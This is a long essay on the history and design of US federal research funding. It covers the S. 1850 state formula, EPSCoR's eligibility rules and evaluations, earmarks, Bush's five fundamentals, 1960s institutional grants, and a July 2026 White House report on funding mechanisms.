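The Senate Committee on Military Affairs printed the bill's text with its report. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the foundation's appropriation for research and development, and take out anything that Congress has expressly appropriated for defence.
2. Set aside at least 25 percent of what remains.
3. Divide two-fifths of that sum equally among the states. Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico count as states, so there are 51 shares.
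4. Divide the other three-fifths among the same 51 in proportion to their populations at the last census.

Each state is due at least its share of a quarter of the non-defence appropriation. Forty percent of that quarter is split into 51 equal shares, and the other 60 percent is divided in proportion to population.

If Congress had appropriated $100 million, the states would have shared $25 million, with $10 million split equally and $15 million in proportion to population. The 1940 census counted about 110,000 people in Nevada and 13.5 million in New York, out of about 133 million in the 51 jurisdictions.

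| | Nevada | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 0.08 percent | 10.1 percent |
| Equal part | $196,000 | $196,000 |
| Part by population | $12,000 | $1,516,000 |
| Total | $208,000 | $1,712,000 |
| Per resident | $1.89 | $0.13 |

New York would have received eight times as much as Nevada in total, but Nevada would have received fifteen times as much per resident. Any state with fewer than about 2.6 million people, the average for the 51, would have received more than under a straight division by population. Even Nevada's share would have been large enough to use, since it equalled nearly fourteen years' salary for the head of the foundation. Large computers may be harder to divide usefully than grants.

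To receive the money, a state's colleges would have had to submit proposals, and the head of the foundation could refuse any institution whose proposals did not fit the foundation's general programme and standards. Within those limits each institution would have "the widest latitude" in choosing projects. Only tax-supported colleges and universities could take part, because the subcommittee thought formula money should go to institutions the public already funded. That excluded Caltech, Harvard and Columbia, three of OSRD's four largest contractors. They could still compete for the rest of the money, including another 25 percent that the bill reserved for nonprofit institutions anywhere in the country.

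The subcommittee feared that if a few large institutions got all the aid, the quality of higher education would become badly uneven. It also thought that some small institutions were well located for research that others could not easily do, such as tropical disease research in Puerto Rico and meteorology in Alaska.

Congress had long paid for farm research in a similar way. Under the Hatch Act of 1887, every state received $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station, usually at its land-grant college (a college the state had founded with the proceeds of federal land). A 1935 law added money in proportion to rural population. S. 1850 also combined equal shares with shares by population, and it listed land-grant colleges among the eligible institutions.

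Bush's plan favoured the best researchers wherever they were and had no geographic formula. Conant, who became the first chairman of the National Science Board, bluntly opposed spreading the money. According to Mazuzan, he said that ten second-rate scientists could not do the work of one "in the first rank". His own university, Harvard, stood to gain from this view, but that doesn't make him wrong. His argument also assumes that the first-rate scientists were already at a few universities. If some were working in Arkansas without equipment, a rule that rewards past results would miss them.

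In the Act of 1950, Congress dropped the formula and only made it an objective of the NSF to strengthen basic research and education "throughout the United States" and "to avoid undue concentration of such research and education". The Act does not define how much concentration is undue. More than sixty years later, Zuckerman, Parker and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research*, still urged the NSF to define the phrase and decide whether it covered the agency's own money or all federal research money.

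### How concentrated the money became

The NSF's early awards went mainly to a few universities in a few places, much as OSRD's contracts had. In the late 1970s a few universities in a few states still received most federal research money, according to *The Role of Politically Motivated Subsidies on University Research Activities*.

Economists often measure this kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one state gets everything. Zuckerman and colleagues put it at 0.68 for NSF research money in 1978 and 0.60 in 2007. The Department of Agriculture, which distributes some of its research money by formula, had a coefficient of about 0.35. The NSF's coefficient also falls to about 0.35 when calculated per resident, so much of the apparent concentration reflects where people live.

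Which states look neglected therefore depends on the measure. Zuckerman and colleagues tried several, and only ten jurisdictions fell below the line on all of them: Puerto Rico, the two Dakotas, Idaho, Nevada, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Mississippi, Kentucky and West Virginia. Congress uses a simpler figure, finding in the U.S. Code's *Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research* section that 28 states and other jurisdictions together receive only about 12 percent of NSF research funding.

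### How EPSCoR works

In the 1970s members of Congress complained that the NSF's money was too concentrated. Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director, convened a task force of the National Science Board in 1977, and the board then approved what is now the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research, or EPSCoR. The first awards, in fiscal 1980, went to Arkansas, Maine, Montana, South Carolina and Kilgore's home state, West Virginia. In 1988 Congress wrote the programme into law for states that had received relatively little federal research money and had shown a commitment to building up their universities.

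S. 1850 would have paid every state indefinitely. EPSCoR's founders wanted to help the weaker states until they could win open competitions. GAO's *Better Reporting Could Give More Visibility into Gains in States' Research Competitiveness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, describes the main parts:

- Eligibility. A state or territory qualifies if it won no more than 0.75 percent of the NSF's money over the last five years, leaving out most EPSCoR money. One that rises above 0.75 percent may stay for up to five years, as long as it remains below 0.8 percent.
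- Infrastructure awards. These pay for laboratories, equipment and new faculty in fields that a state committee chooses. Until 2024 the largest type gave a state up to $20 million over five years.
- Co-funding. Sometimes reviewers recommend a proposal from an eligible state but the NSF division concerned cannot afford it. EPSCoR can then pay up to half the cost.
- Outreach, such as workshops and visits by NSF staff.

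According to NSF's *Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, the programme spent $268 million that year, of which $201 million went to infrastructure awards and $67 million to 298 co-funded grants.

The programme openly accepts some loss of quality at the start. According to an evaluation NSF published in 1999, EPSCoR funded proposals that reviewers judged "good" or "very good" but not "excellent", in the hope that the experience would help scientists win other money later. Conant would have objected to this. EPSCoR's defenders would answer that the programme tries to make scientists better, which Conant's judgement of them at one moment did not take into account.

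EPSCoR grew from five members to 31 at its peak, largely because the NSF changed the eligibility rules. Few members have left for good. Missouri, Tennessee and Utah are no longer members, while Iowa and New Mexico lost their eligibility and regained it. Congress froze the list of members through fiscal 2027 in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Without the freeze, Alabama, which won 0.91 percent of NSF funding in 2020–2024, would have exceeded the eligibility limit.

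### The return of a fixed share

The CHIPS and Science Act also set targets for how much of the NSF's total money should reach EPSCoR states, "to the maximum extent practicable". The target for most research and education money was 16 percent in fiscal 2024 and is 17 percent in fiscal 2026. It reaches 20 percent in fiscal 2029, according to the American Physiological Society. A separate target for scholarships and fellowships was 18 percent in fiscal 2024 and has been 20 percent since fiscal 2025.

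Congress has thus returned to a percentage close to Kilgore's 25, but only for a selected group of states. It left the choice of projects to the NSF's reviewers and set no formula for dividing the money within the group.

The NSF beat both targets in fiscal 2024, with 19.6 percent of the relevant money and 18.6 percent of scholarships going to the 28 eligible jurisdictions. They received $1.306 billion, in amounts ranging from $2.5 million for the US Virgin Islands and $19 million for Wyoming to $115 million for South Carolina. The 19.6 percent share looks higher partly because it includes EPSCoR's own awards and some one-time funding, and because the total it is measured against leaves out polar research and the running costs of large facilities. Among awards to colleges and universities alone, the share was 17.7 percent.

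Either figure is close to the group's share of the population, which is roughly 18 percent. The NSF was already spending about as much per resident in EPSCoR states as elsewhere, and at 20 percent it would be spending more. That weakens the claim that these states are still neglected as a group, though individual states can still receive less than their share. West Virginia, for example, has about half a percent of the country's population but won 0.22 percent of NSF funding in 2020–2024.

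The dollar amounts have been less secure than the percentage share. For fiscal 2026, Senate appropriators wanted at least $255 million for EPSCoR and at least 20 percent of the NSF's regional innovation centres for eligible states, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Congress enacted $250 million for EPSCoR, the same as in 2025. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration has requested $107.7 million, a 57 percent cut, and would reduce the whole agency's budget by 55 percent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion (Council of Graduate Schools, *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table*, 2026). A percentage target gives little protection when the whole budget shrinks. Twenty percent of the requested budget would be about $790 million, far less than the EPSCoR states received in 2024.

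### Did the states become more competitive?

According to the agency's figures, Arkansas's share of NSF funding rose from 0.10 to 0.34 percent between the state's first five years in EPSCoR and 2020–2024. By the same comparison, Idaho's share rose from 0.08 to 0.36 percent and West Virginia's from 0.07 to 0.22 percent, while Maine and Wyoming did not gain. These comparisons can't show how much of the change EPSCoR caused, because they have no control group and the NSF calculated the early and late shares under different rules. States that enter a programme because their funding is unusually low will also often recover somewhat without it.

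GAO did better by comparing participating states with the others from 1972 to 2019, allowing for economic and demographic differences. It found that states that joined between 1980 and 1992 each gained about $1.2 million a year from the NSF, or about 4 percent of the $28 million the average such state received. They gained another $3.4 million a year from other federal agencies, or about 2 percent of the $156 million average. States that joined in 2000 or later showed no significant gain from the NSF, and their money from other agencies fell in the last decade of the study.

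Zuckerman and colleagues estimated a much larger effect. They modelled how fast each group's NSF funding grew between 1980 and 2009, then reran the model without everything associated with EPSCoR. In the second run, the states that joined in 1980 and 1987 averaged about 0.3 percent of NSF funding each instead of 0.5 percent. That gap would be worth around $12 million a year per state at the NSF's 2019 level of university spending. This is ten times GAO's estimate, although GAO averaged over a longer period. The simulation assumes that the early joiners' funding grew faster entirely because of EPSCoR, so its result is better read as an upper limit.

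Estimates of the EPSCoR states' early share of NSF research money differ, so it is unclear how much that share has grown. Zuckerman and colleagues report that it rose by about half, from about 10 percent in 1980 to more than 15 percent. GAO's data show a rise of about a tenth, from 14.6 percent in 1979 to 16 percent in 2019.

The National Academies' *The Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research* (2013) is the most sceptical of the major reviews. It found that eligible states received about the same share of federal money for academic science in 2009 as in 1979, and that since 1990 their proposals to the NSF had succeeded 3 to 5 percent less often than other states'. It cites the economist Yonghong Wu, who argues that universities in the stronger states captured most of the growth in federal funding, so EPSCoR may have kept the gap from widening without closing it. The EPSCoR/IDeA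 Foundation, which advocates for the programme, similarly found that between 2012 and 2021 EPSCoR states did not receive proportionately more federal research money, and that their research spending was more likely than other states' to grow slowly or shrink.

Success rates have since improved. GAO found that between 2011 and 2020 the rate rose from 20 to 27 percent in EPSCoR states and from 22 to 30 percent in other states. In fiscal 2024 colleges in EPSCoR states had a success rate of 31 percent, compared with 27 percent nationally. But the 31 percent includes grants that EPSCoR itself paid for. Subtracting the 298 co-funded grants and the 180 new infrastructure awards leaves a rate of roughly 22 percent. This calculation is crude because the NSF may count awards differently in the two tallies, but the lead seems to depend on the programme's help.

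The states that joined after 2000 may have had little to gain. GAO found that their success rate equaled or exceeded that of non-participants in eight of the ten years it studied. Zuckerman and colleagues also found little difference in the number of proposals per scientist or the size of awards. These states, among them Delaware, Rhode Island and New Hampshire, receive a small share of NSF money mainly because they have few people and few research universities, so a threshold based on a state's total share doesn't distinguish small states from uncompetitive ones.

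The most promising evidence concerns hiring. Universities used EPSCoR money to help hire 1,346 tenure-track scientists, and 78 percent of them still worked in the same state in 2013. In the states that joined in 1980 and 1987, these recruits made up 4 to 6 percent of science and engineering faculty but won 10 to 15 percent of NSF money in the following years. This shows that good scientists would go to these states and stay there, but it doesn't prove that EPSCoR was responsible, because universities may have used the money on candidates they would have hired anyway.

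### What earmarks did to quality

From 1980 onward, universities also used earmarks to get federal research money without merit review. Congress would name a university in a spending bill or the attached report, and the agency was expected to fund it. Earmarks reached $1.67 billion in 2001, a tenth of all federal research money for universities. The University of Georgia's included funds for research on peanut breeding and Vidalia onions. Supporters said that earmarks let overlooked universities build the laboratories they needed to compete, but the money went to 101 of 120 research universities on one list, and those that got earmarks also had more federal research money on average than those that didn't.

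Payne, in *Do Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* (2002), measured what research and doctoral universities produced with earmarked money from 1980 to 1998, using two separate lists of earmarks. Because a laboratory lasts for years, Payne added up each university's earmarks across years instead of matching each year's money to that year's papers. Payne compared each university with itself over time and used instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of the money from whatever made Congress choose the recipient.

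An additional $1 million in earmarks was associated with 21 to 42 more articles, a rise of 8 to 14 percent a year. Citations per article, a rough measure of quality, fell by 9 to 57 percent. A 9 percent fall would have left a university's total citations almost unchanged, because it published more articles, but a 57 percent fall would have cut them by more than half. The two lists of earmarks do not match well, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Earmarks for agriculture had no measurable effect on articles or citations.

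Payne's later paper, *The Effect of Earmarking and Set-Aside Programs on Research Funding and Productivity*, found the opposite pattern for universities in states that qualified for reserved programmes. These universities published fewer papers, but other scientists cited the papers more. Earmarks and reserved programmes both changed the geographic distribution of money only modestly. The difference may lie in how recipients were chosen, since a university seeking EPSCoR money has to satisfy reviewers and one seeking an earmark has to persuade a member of Congress. Payne did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, it is a reason to distinguish geographic spread from political selection.

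### The case for concentrating money

Conant's argument is still persuasive where research depends on a few exceptional people or on expensive equipment. Money reserved for a "very good" proposal in one state cannot go to an "excellent" one elsewhere. The National Academies' committee also said that a federal programme should spend taxpayers' money as effectively as possible, not merely do some good.

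EPSCoR's gains also look small after forty years. GAO could attribute to the program only a few percent of the early states' funding and none of the later states'. Wu's research suggests that part of the money may have replaced what states would have spent themselves. The money can also be spread too thin. When Zuckerman and colleagues wrote, 31 jurisdictions were competing for about $150 million a year, and many divided their share further among research universities, small colleges and community colleges.

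However, none of the evaluations estimates what the same money would have produced at the universities that already win the most research money. Without that comparison, Conant's side can show that EPSCoR's effects were modest, but not that concentrating the money would have done more.

### The case for spreading it

One argument for spreading research money is that a student in South Dakota is more likely to learn research if a nearby university does some. The hiring record suggests that modest help with salaries and laboratories can establish scientists who then win grants on their own. AEI adds that science does better in a pluralistic setting than in one dominated by a few entrenched institutions, and advises lawmakers to follow Kilgore on geography and Bush on basic research. The claim about pluralism is plausible, but the article does not measure the effect.

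Spreading research money may also win political support for the NSF, since senators from states that get almost nothing from the agency have little reason to defend its budget. The 28 EPSCoR jurisdictions include 25 states, which elect half the Senate. If a reserved programme worth about 3 percent of the agency's budget persuades some of their senators to support the rest, it could pay for itself even if it produced no extra science. The same reasoning would have applied to the formula in S. 1850, which would have given money to every state.

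Evidence that spreading research money builds political support for research is mostly indirect. The National Academies' committee credits EPSCoR's state committees with strengthening political support for higher education in several states, but warns that such effects are hard to measure. Zuckerman and colleagues found that in 2009 the governments of EPSCoR states spent more on research, relative to the size of their economies, than those of other states. At the national level, the fiscal 2026 budget provides mixed evidence. Congress kept the NSF's main research account level, which is consistent with the argument. But it cut the NSF's education account by 22 percent while leaving EPSCoR untouched, which suggests that senators may protect their own states' programme without doing much to defend other NSF spending.

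Political support also makes a temporary programme hard to end. EPSCoR is meant to make its member states strong enough to leave, but a state that leaves loses the programme's money, and its senators lose a reason to vote for the programme. The CHIPS and Science Act's freeze on membership fits that incentive, since it kept Alabama in the programme after the state had outgrown it.

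## Should governments fund projects or institutions?

S. 1850 would have determined where the foundation sent part of its money, but a research agency also has to decide what to pay for. A project grant pays for one proposed piece of research, usually for a few years and after a competition. Institutional funding, also called block funding, goes to a university or institute as a whole, which decides how to spend it. American agencies mostly chose project grants after the war, although Bush's 1945 report had leaned towards institutional funding. The White House reopened the question in July 2026. The same choice faces funders of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

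### From application to spending

A project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) goes through roughly these steps:

1. A scientist writes a proposal for a specific piece of work. The White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026) estimates that drafting, gathering early results and getting through the university's own review takes two to four months.
2. A panel of outside scientists, which NIH calls a study section, judges the proposal's merit.
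3. An advisory council recommends which proposals to fund, and NIH makes the award.
4. NIH pays the university, and the scientist spends the money on the proposed work and reports on it.
5. Before the money runs out, the scientist applies again.

The standard NIH grant, the R01, typically pays $250,000 a year. Someone who applies in February probably won't hear by the end of the year.

Institutional funding has fewer steps than project funding. The government sets the amount, either by formula or after judging the institution's overall plan. The institution's leaders divide the money among salaries, equipment and new ideas, and account for it afterwards.

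Whether governments fund projects or institutions, the public loses its money when an experiment fails, but the two forms differ in who bears the other risks. Under project grants, scientists and universities bear the risk that funding stops. A laboratory head who loses a renewal may have to dismiss staff, and the university still has to maintain the building. An institution with block funding can support a group through a bad year, but the government then bears the risk that the institution's leaders will protect weak departments or reward friends, and it may not find out for years.

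### Where indirect costs fit in

A project grant pays direct costs, such as a researcher's salary and chemicals. The project also shares a building, electricity, a library and an accounts office with the rest of the campus. The costs of these shared resources are called indirect costs, or overhead. Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the government. McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, explains that a 50 percent rate lets a university collect up to 50 cents on top of each eligible dollar of direct costs.

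The negotiated rate applies only to eligible direct costs, so the effective rate can be lower. Suppose a grant pays $250,000 in direct costs, including $50,000 for equipment that the rate does not cover. At a 50 percent rate, the university receives half of the remaining $200,000, or $100,000, for overhead. That is an effective rate of 40 percent, and overhead makes up 29 percent of the $350,000 total. This is why the White House can report negotiated rates of 50 to 60 percent at major institutions and effective rates of about 40 percent.

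Since 1991, federal rules have capped the administrative part of a university's overhead rate at 26 percent, so at a university with a 60 percent rate, at least 34 points are for buildings and other facilities. Critics often describe overhead as money for administrators, and administration may well have grown too much, but universities have to cover administrative costs above the cap from other funds.

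With institutional funding, an institution doesn't have to calculate how much of its costs belongs to each project, but it still has to pay for the building.

### What Bush asked for

Bush set out "five fundamentals" for federal support in chapter 6 of his 1945 report, which the National Science Foundation (2023) has reissued:

1. Funds should be stable over a period of years, so that scientists can undertake long programmes.
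2. The agency's members should be citizens chosen only for their interest in its work and their capacity to promote it.
3. The agency should work through contracts or grants to outside organisations and run no laboratories.
4. Colleges, universities and research institutes should keep internal control of policy, personnel, and the method and scope of research. Bush called this "of the utmost importance".
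5. The agency should have discretion over how it divides money among institutions, but it must answer to the President and Congress.

To make the first principle work, Bush wanted the agency to be able to commit current appropriations to programmes of five years or longer. This gives scientists security, but it means the agency can start fewer projects at first. An agency with $100 million can start 100 projects that cost $1 million a year if it pays one year at a time, but only 20 if it sets aside five years' money at the start.

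The fourth principle supports block funding in spirit, because Bush gave control to institutions rather than to the agency or individual scientists. However, he didn't say that the money should arrive as a lump sum. His foundation could make contracts as well as grants, and its divisions would recommend how to allocate research programmes and periodically review their quality. He also wanted it to pay actual costs, without profit, as OSRD had done. Nobody can measure how much of a shared library's cost belongs to one chemistry project, so that rule led naturally to negotiated overhead rates.

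### Why the project grant became standard

While Congress argued about the foundation, other agencies took over OSRD's work. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, NIH inherited 46 medical contracts and built its grants programme on them. NIH expected so little of the programme that it hired Cassius Van Slyke, a Public Health Service veteran recovering from a heart attack, and told him he wouldn't need to work more than two hours a day.

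Van Slyke announced the grants in *Science* in December 1946. He promised scientists freedom from outside control and as little paperwork as possible. He also described the two-stage review that NIH still uses, which resembled how OSRD's medical committee had chosen contracts. Bush had wanted to protect institutions' internal control, but Van Slyke promised independence to "the research worker". A grant for the scientist's own project was an obvious way to protect that independence.

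Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, gives a more general explanation for project funding. Bush's allies justified public money for basic research by arguing that nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful, so the government should fund the best science. By that reasoning, agencies had to judge each project separately, because a university's reputation, a scientist's past success and a state's share of the population are poor guides to which science is best. Peer review also reassured scientists that officials would not choose the research, and it let politicians say that merit had decided who got the money. It suited the Cold War too, because it rewarded individual excellence regardless of who held power.

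The system grew far beyond what its founders had planned. NIH's budget rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. By 1958 a review of NIH had noted that the agency designed its process for a small number of small grants. Bush had doubted in 1945 that reviewers could reliably identify the best work on a large scale. In 1963 he told Congress that the research programme was "overextended" and that too much money would inevitably support mediocre work.

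Laird thinks project grants also caused a shortage of grant money. Any university could win them, so many universities that had done little research hired scientists, started doctoral programmes and required their faculty to bring in grants. The number of American universities offering PhDs rose from 89 in 1945 to 425 in 2003, and demand for grants exceeded any budget Congress was likely to pass. This explanation is plausible, but funding was also growing rapidly, and the history doesn't show how much of the expansion was due to the form of the grants. Universities might have expanded just as eagerly to qualify for block funding.

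### The institutional grants of the 1960s

Both NSF and NIH tried to balance their project grants with general support for institutions. In 1960 Congress let NIH spend up to 15 percent of its research grant money this way, and NIH soon began paying medical schools and other research bodies by formula. NSF started its Institutional Grants for Science in 1961.

To get an institutional grant from NSF, a university president only had to send a short letter promising to spend the money on science. The amount depended on how much the university had won in NSF project grants the previous year. In 1964, NSF paid 100 percent of the first $10,000 of that total, 10 percent of the portion from $10,000 to $1.2 million, 1 percent of the portion from $1.2 million to $3 million, and 0.5 percent of anything above that, with the total payment capped at $150,000 (National Science Foundation, 1964).

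| Qualifying NSF grants | Institutional grant | Share of qualifying grants |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 100 percent |
| $100,000 | $19,000 | 19 percent |
| $1.2 million | $129,000 | 11 percent |
| $10 million | $150,000 | 1.5 percent |

The formula favoured small recipients but still took account of merit, since a college that won no grants got nothing. In 1964 NSF paid $11.4 million to 370 institutions in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Universities spent 40 percent of the 1963 money on equipment and 21 percent on research projects, often in their early stages. One university reported that its most important use of the money was to strengthen the social sciences, which attracted little outside funding. By 1971 NSF was also counting grants from several other agencies, but it paid only 2.25 percent in the step after the first $10,000 (National Science Foundation,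 1971).

The Science Development Program, which NSF announced in March 1964, was much larger and aimed to turn good universities into excellent ones. An applicant submitted a five-year plan for a department, a group of departments or all of its science. NSF would normally pay for the first three years and might supplement the grant for up to two more. It wanted evidence that the university already had some scientific strength and could afford to maintain the improvement afterwards. It told outstanding institutions to rely on existing programmes. Representatives of about 165 colleges and universities came to discuss plans in the first three months, though NSF expected to make only 10 to 15 grants a year.

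Political pressure also shaped the programme. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson complained that a few universities received too much federal research money and told agencies to build up excellence in every part of the country. In September that year Physics Today's *NSF Science Development grants* (1965) reported six more awards ranging from $2.3 million to $4.2 million and another $40 million for the programme in an NSF budget of $480 million.

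GAO reviewed the results for Senator James Pearson in the mid-1970s. The programme had three parts:

- University-wide grants, worth about $177 million, went to some thirty universities between 1965 and 1972. Most were between $3 million and $7 million. They could pay for new professors, buildings, equipment, students and research.
- Special grants, worth about $12 million, went to one or two departments at each of 11 universities whose science NSF thought too weak overall for a university-wide award.
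- Departmental grants, worth $41 million, went to 62 institutions.

Altogether, NSF spent about $230 million at over 100 institutions. A 1975 evaluation by the National Board on Graduate Education found that the money had improved the recipient universities' research capacity. The quality of first-year graduate students rose in the funded departments, but the number of doctorates increased only modestly, and enrolment was largely unrelated to whether a department had a grant.

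The board also thought the programme had largely succeeded in spreading money more widely, but noted that many of the most promising second-rank universities were in regions that already had first-rank ones. Selecting universities by potential therefore led to different choices than selecting them by location, which matters for any similar scheme.

Federal research money did become somewhat less concentrated nationally. The 20 universities that received the most got about 47 percent of it in 1964 and 40 percent in 1974. But over a quarter of the fall in the original 20's share was an accounting change, caused by MIT's formal separation from its Draper Laboratory in 1973. The evaluation also had a selection problem, because NSF had chosen universities that were already good and had money to continue, and some of them would presumably have improved anyway. Drew (1974), in *The College Science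 Improvement Program*, found the same problem in NSF's parallel program for undergraduate colleges, whose recipients were richer and more selective than other colleges. After allowing for these initial differences, Drew still found that students at funded colleges were more likely to aim for a PhD and to plan on doing research.

NSF ended the Science Development Program in 1972, saying that the program had substantially met its objectives and that the country had enough universities capable of high-quality doctoral research in all but a few fields. It did not say that institutional grants had worked worse than project grants. It had always intended the program to pay for a few years of improvement, not a permanent subsidy.

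The Defense Department's version, Project THEMIS, ended for a different reason. It had given $88 million to 78 universities, most of them ranked 50th or lower in federal research money. Members of Congress thought that building up universities was NSF's job, and the department made its last new awards in fiscal 1969. NSF then dropped its own programmes within four years. From then until EPSCoR's first awards in fiscal 1980, no large federal scheme aimed to build up research universities.

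### What comparisons of funding have found

The best-known study examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private philanthropy that picks biomedical scientists and supports them for years without tying the money to a project. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked under ordinary NIH funding. Hughes investigators had five-year appointments, a fairly lenient first review and freedom to change direction. The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

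Appointment as a Hughes investigator raised a scientist's output of papers by about 39 percent, and output of papers among the most-cited 1 percent by about 96 percent. Investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that the scientists were taking greater risks. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to succeed, there would be little reason to expect more failures.

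The study still can't rule out that the institute's judges saw promise that publication records don't show. It also can't separate the effect of freedom from that of extra money and prestige, since the appointment brought all three. It provides little evidence about block funding, because the institute chose individual scientists rather than letting university presidents divide the money. We also don't know whether the method would work for thousands of less accomplished scientists.

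One reason for doubt comes from a survey of American professors in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), which offered each professor a hypothetical grant of randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors slightly more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Professors would give up very little money for a longer grant. They might act differently with real grants, but the survey suggests that much of the Hughes advantage could come from choosing unusual people.

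There is less evidence on block funding itself. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) used a survey of scientists in Japan, where universities give researchers internal block funding and the government also runs grant competitions, to compare the novelty of papers funded each way. Competitively funded papers were more novel on average, but this advantage held only for senior and male researchers. Among junior researchers and women, competitively funded papers were less novel than block-funded ones.

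This finding is useful because an average can hide who benefits. However, the funding was not assigned at random, so scientists may have saved their most original ideas for competitions, or reviewers may have selected those ideas. Novel research also isn't necessarily valuable.

Sandström and van den Besselaar (2018) compared countries in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*. They measured efficiency by how much a country's output of highly cited papers grew for each percentage increase in its research funding. The efficient systems tended to combine a high share of institutional funding with careful evaluation afterwards. Less efficient ones relied on control in advance, through either heavy competition for projects or powerful university managers. A comparison of a few countries can't establish causes. But the finding about managers is still a problem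 for Bush's fourth principle, because managers can control an institution's scientists even when the institution is protected from the government.

GAO compared mechanisms for funding American university research and concluded that the quality of a programme depended more on the university's ability to win funding of any kind than on the mechanism. Scientists' answers about paperwork and resources also varied more by field than by type of grant.

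Newer work mostly addresses narrower questions. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) found that universities receive much less overhead than their negotiated rates imply, and that the universities with the most to lose from a low flat rate were those whose research had the closest links to commercially valuable patents. This shows which universities a cut would hurt most, but not how much research would be lost. Britain's Metascience Unit, set up in 2024 to study research funding, has reported on the consistency of reviewers and on choosing some awards by lottery. These experiments can show funders how to choose among proposals, but not whether to fund research through proposals.

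### The White House report of July 2026

Michael Kratsios's report to President Trump says the government relies too heavily on short project grants to university laboratories. Its main recommendations on the form of funding are:

- People. Agencies should give long grants to outstanding scientists, on the model of the Hughes institute and NIH's Pioneer Award. They should also expand fellowships that students can take to any university.
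- New organisations. Agencies should pay for full-time teams outside universities to solve problems that need 10 to 100 people, tens of millions of dollars and about five years. NSF has begun to do this through X-Labs, which get money as they reach milestones.
- Indirect costs. Agencies should "rein in" overhead that pays for administrative bloat and redirect the money to scientific infrastructure.
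- Selection. Agencies should try fast grants, prizes and "golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the panel would reject.

Kratsios would keep project grants as part of a portfolio that balances funding for people, projects and institutions. X-Labs are closer to institutional funding than to project grants, since a team gets operational autonomy and a budget for its whole programme. In effect, he proposes institutional funding for new institutions and less of it for the old ones. His version differs from Bush's mainly in its milestones, which suit a team building a brain-mapping tool much better than one pursuing an open question.

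rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* makes a similar case, that grants to individual investigators are poorly suited to research that needs large infrastructure or long investment. Some critics feared that X-Labs would take money from ordinary grants. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* replies that NSF's technology directorate is paying for them from its own budget. That answers the charge for now. If NSF's total budget shrinks as much as the administration has requested, the directorates will compete for what is left.

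The argument about overhead is weaker than the one about people. Kratsios points out that universities accept 10 to 15 percent overhead from private funders, but private grants often use laboratories that federal overhead already helps to maintain, and some foundations pay directly for things that federal rules count as indirect. In February 2025 NIH tried to impose a flat 15 percent rate on every institution, and a federal judge blocked it that spring. A scientist with a portable grant still needs a building, so cutting overhead without funding facilities another way would move the cost to universities and states.

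Much of the criticism concerned power more than funding design. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that the report offers no protection for scientific independence, and that paying individuals could move research away from universities' established systems of accountability. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, saw the report as an attempt to copy venture capital. Keivan Stassun, one of the dismissed National Science Board members, thought it would speed up commercialisation but neglect basic research and expert review. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expected the administration to use it to justify further cuts. Kratsios responds that universities have used autonomy to shield themselves from accountability, and that elected officials should set priorities while scientists design and carry out the research.

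Universities formally objected that month to the budget office's grant rule, not to the report. Harvard argued in a letter that the rule would slow advances in health and science and damage the country's security and competitiveness (Sweet, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*, 2026). Boston University's leaders warned that it would limit discovery by "injecting uncertainty" (BU Today, *BU Leaders Ask Federal Government to Reconsider Changes*, 2026).

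Their complaint about uncertainty bears on Kratsios's best proposal. The Hughes investigators could take risks because they expected the money to continue through early failures. A long grant loses its purpose if the agency can end it early, as the rule would allow. That power is also hard to reconcile with the first of Bush's five fundamentals.

On the day the report came out, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, gave science agencies 90 days to plan new funding mechanisms and to study which programmes have the greatest impact. Kratsios wants each agency to have a unit that runs controlled experiments, such as giving golden tickets to some review panels and not others. An agency could also test institutional funding by ranking university plans and drawing lots among those near the cut-off. NSF could have done this in 1964, when far more universities wanted Science Development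 grants than it could pay for.

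## Is one funding agency better than several?

In the late 1960s, a university that the NSF had turned down for a Science Development grant could try the Defense Department's Project THEMIS instead. Neither Bush nor Kilgore had planned for such second chances, because each wanted one main science agency, though they disagreed about who should run it. By the time Congress created the NSF in 1950, three larger funders were already supporting research.

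### How one planned agency became several

According to the National Academies' *The Postwar Organization of Science*, Bush repeatedly named two conditions for federal support of research. The research organisation should get its money directly from Congress, and no body with other duties should control it. He therefore wanted a separate agency. A research office inside the Navy would meet neither condition, since it would compete with ships for money.

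Meanwhile, the armed services were looking for their own way to keep scientists working on weapons after OSRD closed. In September 1944 a joint committee recommended a permanent Research Board for National Security. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, set up a temporary version. Harold Smith, the budget director, warned Roosevelt that a board under the Academy would answer to nobody in government. In March 1945 Roosevelt barred the services from funding the board, and it never ran a programme.

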